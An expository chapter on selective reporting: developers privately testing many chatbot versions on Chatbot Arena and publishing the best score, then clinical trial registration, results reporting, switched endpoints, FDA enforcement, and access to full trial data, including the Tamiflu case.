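An AI developer can privately test many versions of a model and publish only the best score. The best-known example comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks chatbots by popularity rather than danger. A visitor types a request, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model converts the votes into scores that account for the strength of each opponent. On the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead over its rival should win about 64% of the votes between them, and one with a 20-point lead about 53%.

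*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed records of about two million of these contests and found that developers could enter unreleased models under assumed names and did not have to publish the scores. Meta tested 27 versions this way shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten between January and March 2025. According to the paper's conference abstract, the developer with 27 private versions then made one model public, in second place. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the site and had already raised concerns with its operators.

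A measured score $\hat\beta$ is a model's true quality plus some error from the limited number of votes. If a developer draws $N$ versions from the same range of quality and keeps the one with the best score, then on average

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(\hat\beta_1,\ldots,\hat\beta_N)\right] > \mathbb{E}\left[\hat\beta_k\right]$$

This holds even if all the versions are identical, because the winner is then simply the one with the luckiest votes. (A developer that wanted a low score on a danger test could report the minimum instead.)

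Singh and colleagues showed this by secretly entering one model twice. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is not surprising. But if 27 identical models were scored with that margin of error, the highest score would on average be about 20 points too high.

The size of the advantage is disputed. Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation, and they report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. The site's operators, now called Arena, replied that these numbers depend on how much the simulated versions vary, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Arena calculated that a developer that tested 50 versions would gain about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain would shrink towards zero as new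 votes came in. It also denied favouring large companies, saying that any developer could test in private and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models.

Arena is right that new votes gradually remove the effect of luck, but they do not remove the advantage a developer gains by choosing, among versions that really differ, the one Arena's voters like best. Arena considers this choice a benefit because it helps developers find their best model, but the voters' favourite may not be better at anything else. When Singh and colleagues trained a model partly on Arena data, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that an automated judge, not people, had scored that test. The version of Llama 4 that Meta entered in Arena was also not the one the public could download. In a statement that Willison (2025) quoted, Arena said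 Meta should have made it clearer that the version it entered was customised to appeal to human voters.

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions a developer could test at once, for instance to three. Arena has done neither. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) expressly allows all developers to test several versions in private. Arena also began to mark scores based on votes cast before a model's release as preliminary until enough new votes came in.

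Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the operators would no longer stop a test of a public model once it had begun, and a developer that wanted a score listed just before release had to confirm in writing that the tested model was the one it would release. A later version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these requirements, but private test results still go only to the developer, which may withdraw a model before the test ends. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records no limit on private versions between late April and late October 2026.

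Waiting for new votes removes most of the effect of luck, because the final score then works like a repeat trial of the chosen model. But the public still does not learn how many versions the developer tried or how the others scored.

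## Trial registration and mandatory results reporting

Turner and colleagues could trace the unpublished antidepressant trials because companies had to tell the FDA about every trial they meant to use in an application. Doctors had no such list, and trial registration gives them one. A sponsor enters the trial and its main plan in a public, dated register before enrolling the first patient. Results reporting is a separate duty, which requires the sponsor to post the results by a deadline after the trial ends, whatever the outcome.

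Registration and results reporting each achieve little without the other. If the sponsor of our failed heart pill registers its trial but posts no results, doctors will know that the trial took place but not that the pill failed. If the sponsor posts results without having registered the trial, they can't check which endpoint it had planned to use.

### What an entry contains and leaves out

The US National Library of Medicine runs the largest register, ClinicalTrials.gov. *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials* (Decker and Ottaviani, 2023) lists the required contents of the first entry, which are the trial's title, design, timeline, primary outcome measures, eligibility criteria, locations and sponsor. When the results are due, the sponsor adds tables showing how many patients went through each stage, what the groups were like at the start, which harmful events occurred, and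 how the groups compared on every primary and secondary outcome. These tables only summarize the clinical study report that the regulator receives.

The first entry does not have to include a full analysis plan, and few do. The entry for our heart pill could name heart attacks within three years as the endpoint but leave open which patients to count and what to adjust for. Since 2017, US sponsors have had to submit their protocol and analysis plan along with the results, but by then the data are in. An original entry can therefore expose a hidden trial or a switched endpoint, but often not a changed analysis. (A register of AI danger tests would have the same weakness if developers entered the name of each test without saying how they would elicit the model's abilities.)

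Sponsors can also edit an entry at any time, and often do. The register keeps every version but shows the latest, so readers have to look through the entry's history to find the original plan. Decker and Ottaviani explain that the register's main purpose was to collect information on all trials, including unsuccessful ones that would never be published in a journal, and that holding researchers to a plan was secondary.

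### How the two duties became compulsory

A 1997 US law created ClinicalTrials.gov for trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases, and the register opened in 2000. Many sponsors ignored it, and Sim and Detmer (2005) noted in *Beyond Trial Registration* that compliance was incomplete even where the law required registration.

The scandal that changed this involved paroxetine, the antidepressant that did much better in its maker's trials than in other people's. In 2004 New York State sued the maker, GlaxoSmithKline, for suppressing trials in which the drug had increased suicidal thinking in children. The company settled for $2.5 million, according to Sim and Detmer. The Good Men Project's *In a Long-Awaited Move, FDA Enforces Trial Result Transparency* (a 2026 reprint from the magazine *Undark*) reports that the hidden results also showed the drug did not help adolescents.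 The FDA later required its most serious warning on the labels of certain antidepressants, including paroxetine.

In 2004, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which represents many of the leading journals, announced that its members would consider a trial for publication only if the researchers had registered it "at or before the onset of patient enrollment". The rule took effect in 2005. The editors had no legal powers, but most researchers and companies wanted to publish in their journals. The rule did not constrain sponsors who were willing to leave a trial unpublished, and it did not require anyone to post results.

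Congress added that requirement in 2007, but the question of which trials the law covered took ten years to settle. *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) describes how competing readings of the law made it impossible to say with confidence who was breaking it. The government proposed a clarifying rule in 2015 and published it in 2016. The rule took effect in 2017, and the first results under it were due in January 2018.

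The rule covers trials that test FDA-regulated products and have some link to the United States, except the earliest small trials in people and feasibility studies of devices. Sponsors can get extra time if the FDA has not yet approved the product. In February 2020, a federal court extended the reporting duty to trials from 2007 to 2017, according to *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*. The same study found that in October 2020, thirty British universities had 1,468 completed trials on the US register without summary results, and that American law required results for only four of those trials.

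The European Union already required sponsors to post results within 12 months. A 2014 regulation moved trials to a new database, which opened in 2022. Sponsors also use it to apply for permission to run a trial.

| Rule | When to register the plan | When to post results | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal editors' rule, in force from 2005 | By the time the first patient joins | No duty | Member journals will not consider the article |
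| US law of 2007, with its 2017 rule | Within 21 days after the first patient joins | Within a year of the last measurement of the primary outcome | Fines, loss of federal grants, court action |
| EU regulation of 2014, in use from 2022 | With the application to run the trial | Within a year of the trial's end | Fines |

American law thus allows a sponsor to register a trial three weeks after it has begun. The journal editors do not.

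### Fewer successes after 2000

If researchers used to choose their endpoints after seeing the data, and registration stopped them, a smaller share of trials should have found a benefit once registration spread. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, found such a drop among 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards (p = 0.0005).

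None of the earlier trials had been registered before publication, and all of the later ones had. Kaplan and Irvin also found that 12 of the 25 later trials reported a significant favourable effect on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to present that measure as the main result, 12 to 14 of the 25 trials would have looked like successes, which is roughly half and close to the success rate before 2000.

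But a before-and-after comparison cannot show that registration caused the fall, because it also reflects everything else that changed around the same time. Every early trial was unregistered and every late one was registered, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of registration from the effect of the date.

Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations for the fall in successes. Later trials might have faced stronger competitors, but about 60% of the trials used a placebo in both periods. Industry might have withdrawn its support, but companies had contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials. Publication bias would not produce such a fall, and nearly all trials of this size are published.

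Two explanations are harder to dismiss. Ordinary care for heart patients has improved, so a new treatment has fewer heart attacks to prevent and any benefit is harder to detect. The Institute also took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. It may have preferred questions whose answers were uncertain, which would produce more null results.

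The trials also differed in what they measured. Judging by Kaplan and Irvin's list, about 16 of the 30 earlier trials had a primary outcome such as blood pressure, weight or artery width, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. It is usually easier to change a measurement like this than to prevent deaths. But the success rate fell at least as steeply among the trials that counted deaths, heart attacks and other illness, where about 7 of 14 succeeded before 2000 and 1 of 21 afterwards.

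The dates of the trials are a more serious problem for the idea that registration was responsible. Of the 25 later trials, 18 began before ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, so their researchers cannot have registered them there before enrolling patients. Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if its entry came before publication, which could be years after the first patient joined. Yet only one of those 18 trials found a benefit. Perhaps having to name an endpoint before publication was enough to constrain researchers, or perhaps something else had already changed.

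Null results are also normal in very large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* examined 120 of them and found that 33 (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. The 8% in Kaplan and Irvin's later group is below that rate, but the 57% in their earlier group is further from it. Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that their study cannot establish a cause. It gives good reason to suspect that some of the early successes were not genuine, but it is weaker evidence that registration stopped such results.

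### Results that only just reach significance

A better test compares registered and unregistered trials from the same years. Decker and Ottaviani did this with 4,810 drug trials with at least one exact p-value for a primary outcome reported on ClinicalTrials.gov. Sponsors registered 3,604 of them by the start date and the other 1,206 later.

Their method relies on the fact that 0.05 is only a convention. Nothing about a drug makes a p-value of 0.049 much more likely than one of 0.051. If many more results fall just on the successful side of the line, researchers have probably tried several analyses until one crossed it, or left out results that did not. Decker and Ottaviani first converted each p-value to a z-score:

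$$z = -\Phi^{-1}\left(\frac{p}{2}\right)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. A p-value of 0.05 becomes a z-score of 1.96, and smaller p-values become larger z-scores. Let $f(z)$ be the density of z-scores, meaning how thickly the results are packed around each value. If nobody selects results, the density should be the same immediately on either side of the line:

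$$\lim_{z \uparrow 1.96} f(z) = \lim_{z \downarrow 1.96} f(z)$$

In the trials registered late, about 54% more results for primary outcomes narrowly achieved significance than narrowly missed it. The trials registered on time had no significant jump at the threshold. Secondary outcomes had none in either group, which makes sense because approval and publication depend mainly on the primary outcome.

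Careful sponsors may both register on time and report honestly, in which case registration would only be a sign of good habits. Trials registered on time were more likely to be blinded and to have an independent committee monitoring the data. Decker and Ottaviani adjusted for such features when they compared the share of results in a narrow band on each side of the line, and the difference between the two groups hardly changed. It also persisted when they compared trials by the same sponsor, which removes the effect of any habits a sponsor applies to all its trials. A sponsor could still treat some of its trials more carefully than others, and Decker and Ottaviani do not claim to have proved that registration causes honest reporting.

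Their test also can't detect weak comparators, which can produce a very small p-value without any manipulation of the analysis, or unreported trials, which provide no p-value to test. Only 9.5% of the eligible trials gave an exact p-value for a primary outcome. These trials were larger and more often blinded than the rest, so they may be among the more honestly conducted.

Other research that Decker and Ottaviani cite is mixed. Oostrom found that registration reduced sponsorship bias in trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. Fang, Gordon and Humphreys found no evidence that the journals' requirement had reduced publication bias. In economics, Brodeur and colleagues found that registering an experiment did not reduce the excess of barely significant results, but that the excess was smaller in experiments with a complete analysis plan. Although that result comes from another field, it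 suggests that an analysis plan, which medical registry entries usually lack, is important to making registration work.

Late registration is also common, accounting for a quarter of the trials in Decker and Ottaviani's sample and more than half of the eligible trials that had posted no results. A sponsor can even register a trial after it ends, when it may already know which endpoint came out well. Decker and Ottaviani found that the jump at the significance threshold came mainly from trials registered late by more than a tenth of the trial's length. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* followed 1,091 university-affiliated trials that reached their main endpoint between 2014 and 2017, and found that researchers had registered only 64% of them in advance.

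### What journals did about switched endpoints

A registry entry helps against switched endpoints only if someone checks articles against it and journals correct the errors. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) tested in *COMPare* whether journals would correct them. For six weeks in the autumn of 2015, the team checked every trial published in five leading medical journals, 67 in all. They compared each article with the protocol written before the trial or, if that was not public, with the registry entry.

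All five journals endorsed CONSORT, a reporting standard that allows researchers to change their outcomes if they disclose and explain the change. Goldacre and colleagues therefore counted declared changes as correct. Even so, 58 of the 67 trials (87%) broke the standard. On average, an article left out almost half of the planned secondary outcomes and added about five new outcomes without saying they were new.

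The 87% includes trials whose only fault concerned a secondary outcome. Failures that could overturn a trial's conclusion were less common, but 13 trials (19%) omitted at least one of their planned primary outcomes. Accuracy also varied widely by journal. The *New England Journal of Medicine* correctly reported 27 of 28 primary outcomes, while *Annals of Internal Medicine* correctly reported four of nine.

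For each of the 58 trials, the team sent the journal a short letter listing the discrepancies, without speculating about motives.

| Journal | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 |
| *British Medical Journal* | 2 | 2 |
| *The Lancet* | 20 | 16 |
| *Journal of the American Medical Association* | 11 | 0 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 20 | 0 |

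*The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to publish a letter. The *British Medical Journal* published the two letters it received only as online comments, but it formally corrected one of the articles. The *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that it used its own judgement about which outcomes to report. *Annals* suggested that switching outcomes was acceptable if it did not affect a trial's main results. Some editors did not seem to know that the standard they had endorsed allows trials to change outcomes if they declare the change.

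Editors have some reason to use their own judgement, since a trial can have a dozen secondary outcomes and an article has limited space. Some of the discrepancies were surely harmless, but readers can't judge which ones without knowing about them, and the authors had declared few. Checking was also slow, at one to seven hours per trial, and only 29 of the 67 trials had a public protocol from before the start. The researchers who did the checking know of two mistakes among the 756 discrepancies they reported, and they disclosed that they had added two outcomes to their own study after it began.

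### How many sponsors post their results

DeVito and colleagues carried out the first full count of trial results reported under the 2017 rule. By September 2019, results were due for 4,209 trials. Sponsors had posted 1,722 of them (41%) on time and another 964 late. The remaining 1,523 (36%) had no results on the register. The share posted on time had not improved since July 2018.

Companies were better at reporting results on time than universities and hospitals. After adjustment for the type and size of the trial and other features, a company's odds of reporting on time were about three times those of a sponsor that was neither a company nor part of the US government. But once a trial was overdue, a company was more likely than other sponsors to leave it unreported. US government trials had the lowest rate of on-time reporting, at 31%. Sponsors with many registered trials were far more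 likely to report than those with few.

The figures for 2026 are somewhat better. In April the FDA announced that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results on the register. An independent tracker puts the share at 21.5%, according to *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* by TranspariMED, which campaigns for trial reporting. The estimates differ partly because it is hard to tell which trials the law covers, and King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results* points out that the FDA did not say which years it had examined.

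Both figures are lower than the 36% of 2019. Some of that improvement would have occurred even if sponsors had not changed their behaviour, because the older trials have now had several more years to report late. Better evidence of progress comes from a study that compared reporting before and after the 2017 rule and found improvement, especially in trials funded by the National Institutes of Health. Tidmarsh, who co-authored the study, describes it in *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity*, which appeared while he was head of the FDA's drug centre. Punctuality is harder to track. The *Undark* article says that as many as 59% of trials miss the deadline, but this matches the 2019 count and may repeat it.

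Sponsors posted results to Europe's new database on time for 49.6% of trials and complete results for only 42%, according to *В Европе результаты половины КИ публикуют с нарушением правил раскрытия информации*, an article in the Russian trade journal Pharmvestnik about a 2026 report by the American news site STAT. Some uploaded a document saying that they were still processing the data, long after the 12-month deadline. Others uploaded blank files or a copy of the trial's design, apparently so that the system would record a submission and they would avoid a fine. The analysis had not yet been peer reviewed, and the founder of TranspariMED co-wrote it. If it is right, a count of submissions overstates how much doctors can learn from them.

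### Fines that nobody has paid

The FDA can fine a sponsor that does not report, but it did not explain how until 2020, in *Civil Money Penalties Relating to the ClinicalTrials.gov Data Bank*. Clinical Research News' *FDA Releases Civil Money Penalties Procedures For Not Posting Clinical Trials, Results* (2020) sets out the steps. The agency first sends a pre-notice letter and waits 30 days. If the results are still missing, it publishes a formal notice of noncompliance and allows another 30 days. After that, it may seek up to $10,000 for all violations in one proceeding, plus $10,000 a day.

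A sponsor that refused to comply for another year could thus owe about $3.7 million. That would ruin a small company or a university research group. But it is only around a tenth of what an average late-stage trial costs, and much less than a large company might lose if doctors learned that one of its best-selling drugs did not work.

The FDA sent its first formal notice in April 2021, more than thirteen years after Congress passed the law. *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026) counts 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices by April 2026. The FDA's public list shows no fines for any of the eight. In October 2026 the agency sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). DeVito's tracker estimates that the FDA could have collected more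 than $120 billion in fines. That is a theoretical maximum, not a sum owed, because daily fines begin only after a sponsor ignores a formal notice, and the FDA has sent so few.

Notices seem to get sponsors to comply. The campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines says those the FDA had issued were highly successful. The group petitioned the agency to impose fines and publish its pre-notices. The FDA agreed to publish the pre-notices but refused to commit to fines, citing its discretion, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

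TranspariMED blames the way Congress wrote the law. FDA staff have to check each trial's files to establish whether the law covers it, which makes a formal case slow and expensive. On 30 March 2026 the agency tried a cheaper approach and sent automated messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, responsible for over 3,000 trials, asking them to check whether they owed results and to post them voluntarily. The FDA had probably never contacted most of them about this duty before.

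Whether reminders are enough depends on why results are missing. Marty Makary, then head of the FDA, said that companies were "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results". Wicks and Clissold, who write for a blog on FDA law, think this happens in only a few cases. In their experience, sponsors miss deadlines because staff leave, nobody knows whose job it is to report, or the company no longer exists. Neither side gives figures on motives, and the FDA counted missing results in its analysis but did not establish why they were missing. The reasons matter beyond enforcement because missing results bias the public record only if sponsors leave out bad results more often than good ones.

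Some years ago, Europe's drug regulator began emailing sponsors automated reminders to report their results. It had no legal power to enforce reporting, but reporting rates then rose substantially, even for very old trials. Sensible Medicine's *The FDA has an invisible clinical trials problem* adds that the gains were greatest in countries whose own regulators had also sent reminders. This is another before-and-after comparison, but the difference between countries makes it somewhat more convincing. Reminders may work on sponsors that have forgotten to report, but they are less likely to sway a company that has decided to hide a damaging trial.

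Experts who have pressed for enforcement disagree about the FDA's new approach. DeVito told *Undark* that the messages alone might scare enough sponsors into reporting, but worried that the FDA would not send more. Christopher Morten, a law professor who led the petition effort, feared that the messages were more symbolic than substantive. Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania said the agency should impose fines. The FDA has not said whether it will send more messages. TranspariMED plans to request the list of recipients, check how many have since posted their results, and name those that have not.

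## Regulators' and researchers' access to full trial data

Even when a sponsor posts its results on time, the tables on ClinicalTrials.gov give only totals for each group. They don't show how doctors classified each patient's illness or whether a different analysis would change the result. Readers need the underlying records to check these things, and for most trials only the sponsor and perhaps a regulator have them.

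### From the article to the patient

Outsiders may see a trial in anything from a few pages of text to a separate record for every patient.

| What the reader has | What it contains | What it first makes visible |
|---|---|---|
| Journal article | The results the authors chose to present | Spin, if the article gives the result for the primary endpoint |
| Registry entry and posted results | The main plan, and totals for each planned outcome and for harmful events | Unpublished trials and switched endpoints |
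| Clinical study report | The full protocol and its amendments, the analysis plan and detailed tables | Changed analyses, vague definitions and flaws in blinding |
| Patient-level data | Each participant's measurements and events | Misclassified events, and results that depend on one choice of analysis |

Requiring sponsors to post results helps only if they comply. According to Bruckner (2026), in *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting*, 20 health groups wrote to the European Medicines Agency (EMA) in June 2026 after a finding that half of European trials broke the reporting rules. In July, the EMA, which oversees drug approval for the European Union, announced measures to improve reporting.

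A clinical study report explains how the sponsor produced its numbers. It can include the blank forms on which doctors recorded symptoms, the list that assigned patients to treatments, and certificates showing what the capsules contained. If the protocol for our heart pill never defined a heart attack, different hospitals may have counted different things. A journal article could easily leave this out, but a reader of the study report would notice the missing definition.

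Patient-level data let an outsider redo the sponsor's analysis. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 patients on the pill stopped taking it, while everyone on placebo continued, and the sponsor left those 100 out of the analysis. The other 900 had 64 heart attacks, compared with 100 among the 1,000 on placebo. The risk ratio is 0.71, with a 95% interval of 0.53 to 0.96, so the pill seems to work.

A good study report would disclose the exclusion, but a researcher can't undo it without knowing what happened to the 100 excluded patients. If 24 of them had heart attacks, the pill group had 88 in all. The ratio becomes 0.88 and the interval runs from 0.67 to 1.16, which is a null result.

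Researchers who reanalysed Study 329, a trial of paroxetine in adolescents, used individual patients' records to find harms that the original article had understated. But even these records contain only what doctors and hospitals wrote down, so a reanalysis will not reliably expose a hospital that invented its patients, although odd patterns in the data may help inspectors decide where to look.

### What the FDA and the EMA receive

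Companies send the FDA patient-level data in a standard electronic format, and FDA statisticians rerun the main analyses and try others. The EMA has worked mostly from companies' summaries and study reports. When companies send it individual records, these usually come as PDF listings, which are hard to analyse, as EMA's *Use of clinical study data in medicine evaluation* explains. *Clinical trials raw data pilot* (Rueckbeil, 2024) notes that the EMA can request electronic data but does not receive them by default.

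An FDA reviewer who wonders about the 100 missing patients can therefore add them back and rerun the analysis. A European reviewer would normally ask the company to do this, which means that the company checks its own product, and only if the regulator thinks to ask.

In July 2022, the EMA launched a pilot in which companies could volunteer patient-level data with their applications. The pilot had included five applications by December 2023. EMA's *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation* reports interim findings, largely from a survey of the participants. Of those who answered, 83% saw some added value for assessing drugs, such as a better understanding of the application or fewer questions to send to the company, and 93% saw some added value for choosing which trial sites to inspect.

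These figures reflect the opinions of people who took part in the pilot. The interim report describes no case in which a reanalysis changed a decision. A company that expected awkward questions about its data would also have had little reason to volunteer. The pilot is decent evidence that European regulators can use patient-level data, but it provides little evidence of how many errors they would catch.

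Participants thought that statistical reanalysis was most useful for complex applications and for drugs whose benefits did not clearly outweigh their harms. The EMA therefore suggested simple checks for every application and deeper analysis for selected ones. The extra work did not appear to impair assessments, but the agencies needed more statistical programmers, biostatisticians and specialists in modelling how drugs move through and act on the body. Officials from countries not leading an assessment also analysed the data and used their findings in their comments.

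EMA's *Network Data Steering Group (NDSG)* (2026) reports that thirteen applications had been selected for the pilot by December 2025. According to EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of an April meeting, the pilot was to run until the end of 2026 and then lead into a new EU pharmaceutical law. That law will require electronic trial data with most first applications to the EMA.

The law enters into force on 23 December 2026, according to RAPS's *EU's new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026). But companies have a two-year transition, and Mondaq's *The EU Pharma Package* (2026) predicts that the main changes will come no earlier than 2028. Until then, the EMA will keep deciding on most drugs without doing its own analysis of the trial data.

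### Tamiflu

Roche sells the influenza drug oseltamivir as Tamiflu. Governments around the world stockpiled it for use in a pandemic, partly because they believed it would prevent serious complications as well as shorten the illness.

Much of the evidence for this belief came from a 2003 article by Kaiser and colleagues, which pooled ten Roche-funded trials and found that the drug cut bronchitis, pneumonia and similar complications requiring antibiotics by about 55%. Only two of the ten trials had been published in full in journals.

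Cochrane's reviewers relied on that article in their 2006 review of Tamiflu. Three years later Keiji Hayashi, a Japanese paediatrician, pointed out that they had accepted results from eight trials that nobody outside Roche could examine. The reviewers asked Roche for the data. It offered some if they signed a confidentiality agreement, which they refused to do. When they updated their review in December 2009, they left out the eight trials and could no longer confirm that Tamiflu prevented complications.

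The American label for Tamiflu already stated that the drug had not been shown to prevent serious bacterial complications, while the European label described a reduction in chest complications. The labels may have differed because the FDA had patient-level data and the EMA worked from the company's reports, but the agencies could also have applied different standards to the same evidence.

Roche promised in 2009 to release its study reports, but at first supplied only parts of them. The reviewers and the *British Medical Journal* then campaigned for the rest. MDedge describes four years of pressure on Roche and on GlaxoSmithKline, which makes a similar drug, zanamivir. The reviewers received the full reports in 2013.

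Jefferson, Jones and colleagues (2014) based their new review, *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children*, on 107 study reports instead of journal articles. The reports totalled more than 160,000 pages. The review analysed 20 trials of oseltamivir with 9,623 participants and 26 trials of zanamivir with 14,628.

Oseltamivir shortened the time until adults' symptoms first eased from 7 days to 6.3, a difference of 16.8 hours (95% confidence interval 8.4 to 25.1). Symptoms eased about 29 hours sooner in otherwise healthy children, but the drug had no clear effect in children with asthma.

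Jefferson and colleagues found that oseltamivir had no significant effect on hospital admissions. It reduced reported pneumonia in adults by one percentage point, but the trials did not define pneumonia and doctors had not confirmed these cases. The effect was not significant in the five trials that used a more detailed diagnostic form.

For every 28 adults treated with oseltamivir, one extra person felt nauseous, and for every 22, one extra person vomited. In trials of healthy people taking it to prevent influenza, the drug reduced the number who fell ill with influenza but increased headaches and psychiatric problems. There was about one extra psychiatric case for every 94 people, though the interval around that figure is very wide (36 to 1,538).

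The study reports also revealed weaknesses in the trials. In 11 oseltamivir trials, for instance, the placebo did not look identical to the drug, so some patients or doctors might have guessed who was taking which.

Roche rejected the review in a statement reported in Pulse Today's *Gold standard review casts further doubt on benefit of antivirals for flu*, calling the methodology "often unclear and inappropriate" and warning of serious consequences for public health. It said it stood behind its data and the health agencies that recommended the drug.

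### The same trials, analysed patient by patient

*Oseltamivir treatment for influenza in adults*, a competing analysis published by Dobson and colleagues in 2015, used patient-level data from nine Roche trials with 4,328 adults. It focused on patients with laboratory-confirmed influenza. Roche funded the work through an unrestricted grant.

| Outcome in adults | Jefferson and colleagues, all patients | Dobson and colleagues, confirmed influenza |
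|---|---|---|
| Time until symptoms eased | 16.8 hours shorter | 25.2 hours shorter |
| Hospital admission | No significant effect | 0.6% on the drug, 1.7% on placebo |
| Chest complications | One point less unconfirmed pneumonia | Complications needing antibiotics 4.9% on the drug, 8.7% on placebo |

The two teams agreed more on symptoms than the table suggests. When Dobson and colleagues counted everyone in the trials, including people who turned out not to have influenza, the benefit was 17.8 hours, only an hour more than Jefferson and colleagues had found. The figures for nausea and vomiting were also nearly identical.

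The disagreement was about which patients to count. Oseltamivir acts on the influenza virus, so including people with other infections, who can't benefit, dilutes the effect. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* notes that the later analysis found no benefit for patients who had similar symptoms without the virus. But a doctor often has to decide on treatment before a laboratory result is available, and the average over all patients is more relevant to that decision.

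There is also a statistical objection to counting only confirmed cases. The trials identified infection partly by a rise in antibodies measured after treatment began. Jefferson and colleagues found that fewer patients on oseltamivir than on placebo had such a rise. If the drug affects who counts as infected, comparing only the infected patients in each group is no longer fair, because randomisation balanced only the full groups.

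Later evidence supports the doubts about hospital admissions. In 2023, Hanula and colleagues pooled 15 trials of outpatients with confirmed influenza and found no significant reduction in admissions (risk ratio 0.77, interval 0.47 to 1.27), though a useful reduction is still possible.

The full reports confirmed that Tamiflu had a modest effect on symptoms, but left the claim on which governments had partly based their stockpiles without firm support. They also did not settle how to treat people already seriously ill in hospital, since the trials mainly tested the drug in outpatients. *ECDC expert opinion on efficacy and effectiveness of neuraminidase inhibitors* (Penttinen and Catchpole, 2016) reports that European countries generally continued to recommend these drugs for seriously ill hospital patients, while only a minority recommended them for outpatients at higher risk.

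### Whether a study report is a trade secret

The EMA has two policies on giving outsiders the documents it holds. Policy 0043, adopted in 2010, lets people request documents one at a time. It followed a complaint by two Danish researchers after the EMA, citing commercial interests, refused to give them study reports on two anti-obesity drugs. The European Ombudsman ruled against the agency. The Tamiflu reviewers obtained some of their first study reports from the EMA under this policy.

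Under Policy 0070, adopted in 2014, the EMA publishes study reports itself after it decides on a drug. Anyone who registers can read them, once the company has removed details that could identify patients and the EMA has agreed to any commercial redactions. The agency planned to publish patient-level data later but has not done so.

The EMA published the first reports under Policy 0070 in 2016. In 2018, it suspended most publication while it moved from London to Amsterdam because of Brexit. It made an exception for Covid products and resumed publication for other new drugs in September 2023. For almost five years, researchers had to request each document for most newly approved drugs.

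Drug companies challenged the policy on requests in court. AbbVie and InterMune sued in 2013 to stop the EMA from releasing their reports and won temporary orders, but neither case ended in a ruling that the reports were confidential. In other cases, PTC Therapeutics, which makes a drug for a muscle-wasting disease, and the animal-health company Intervet argued that the law should presume such reports to be confidential as a whole.

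Drug companies had good reason to object to releasing their study reports, which are expensive to produce and could help a competitor design its own trials or seek approval in another country. But in January 2020, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that these reports are not generally presumed confidential. A company that wants to withhold a passage must explain specifically how releasing it would cause harm.

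The FDA receives more data from companies than the EMA does but publishes less of it. After approving a drug, the FDA releases its own reviewers' assessments, which Turner and colleagues used to trace the antidepressant trials. It does not routinely publish the companies' study reports.

### Asking companies for patient-level data

Researchers who want patient-level data usually go through a data-sharing platform. The Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) Project handles requests for data from trials by Johnson & Johnson and other companies. Vivli, which opened in 2018, brings together data from trials by many companies and universities. A researcher submits a plan, reviewers decide whether it has scientific merit, and the researcher signs an agreement not to identify patients. The researcher then normally analyzes the data on a secure server, without getting a copy of the records.

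YODA's first project examined a protein that surgeons used in spinal operations to make bone grow. After critics accused company-funded researchers of understating the protein's harms, Medtronic, the device company that sold it, gave YODA its trial data, and YODA commissioned two teams to analyse them separately. The teams reported in 2013, and neither found that patients did meaningfully better with the protein than with an ordinary bone graft.

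Few researchers use the platforms to check trials in this way. *Use of Open Access Platforms for Clinical Trial Data* (Navar et al., 2016) examined three platforms that together offered 3,255 trials. By the end of 2015, researchers had requested only 15.5% of them. Most requests were to study new questions rather than to check the original result. The platforms were new then, so the figures may understate present use.

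It is uncertain how often reanalyzing a trial changes the result. Ebrahim and colleagues, in *Reanalyses of Randomized Clinical Trial Data* (2014), found 37 published reanalyses, 13 of which (35%) led to a different interpretation. But a reanalysis that overturns a famous trial is easier to publish than one that confirms it, so the true share is probably lower. Naudet and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem by requesting data from all 37 trials they found in two journals that required data sharing. They obtained adequate data for 17 and fully reproduced the main results of 14. None of the 17 reanalyses led to a different conclusion.

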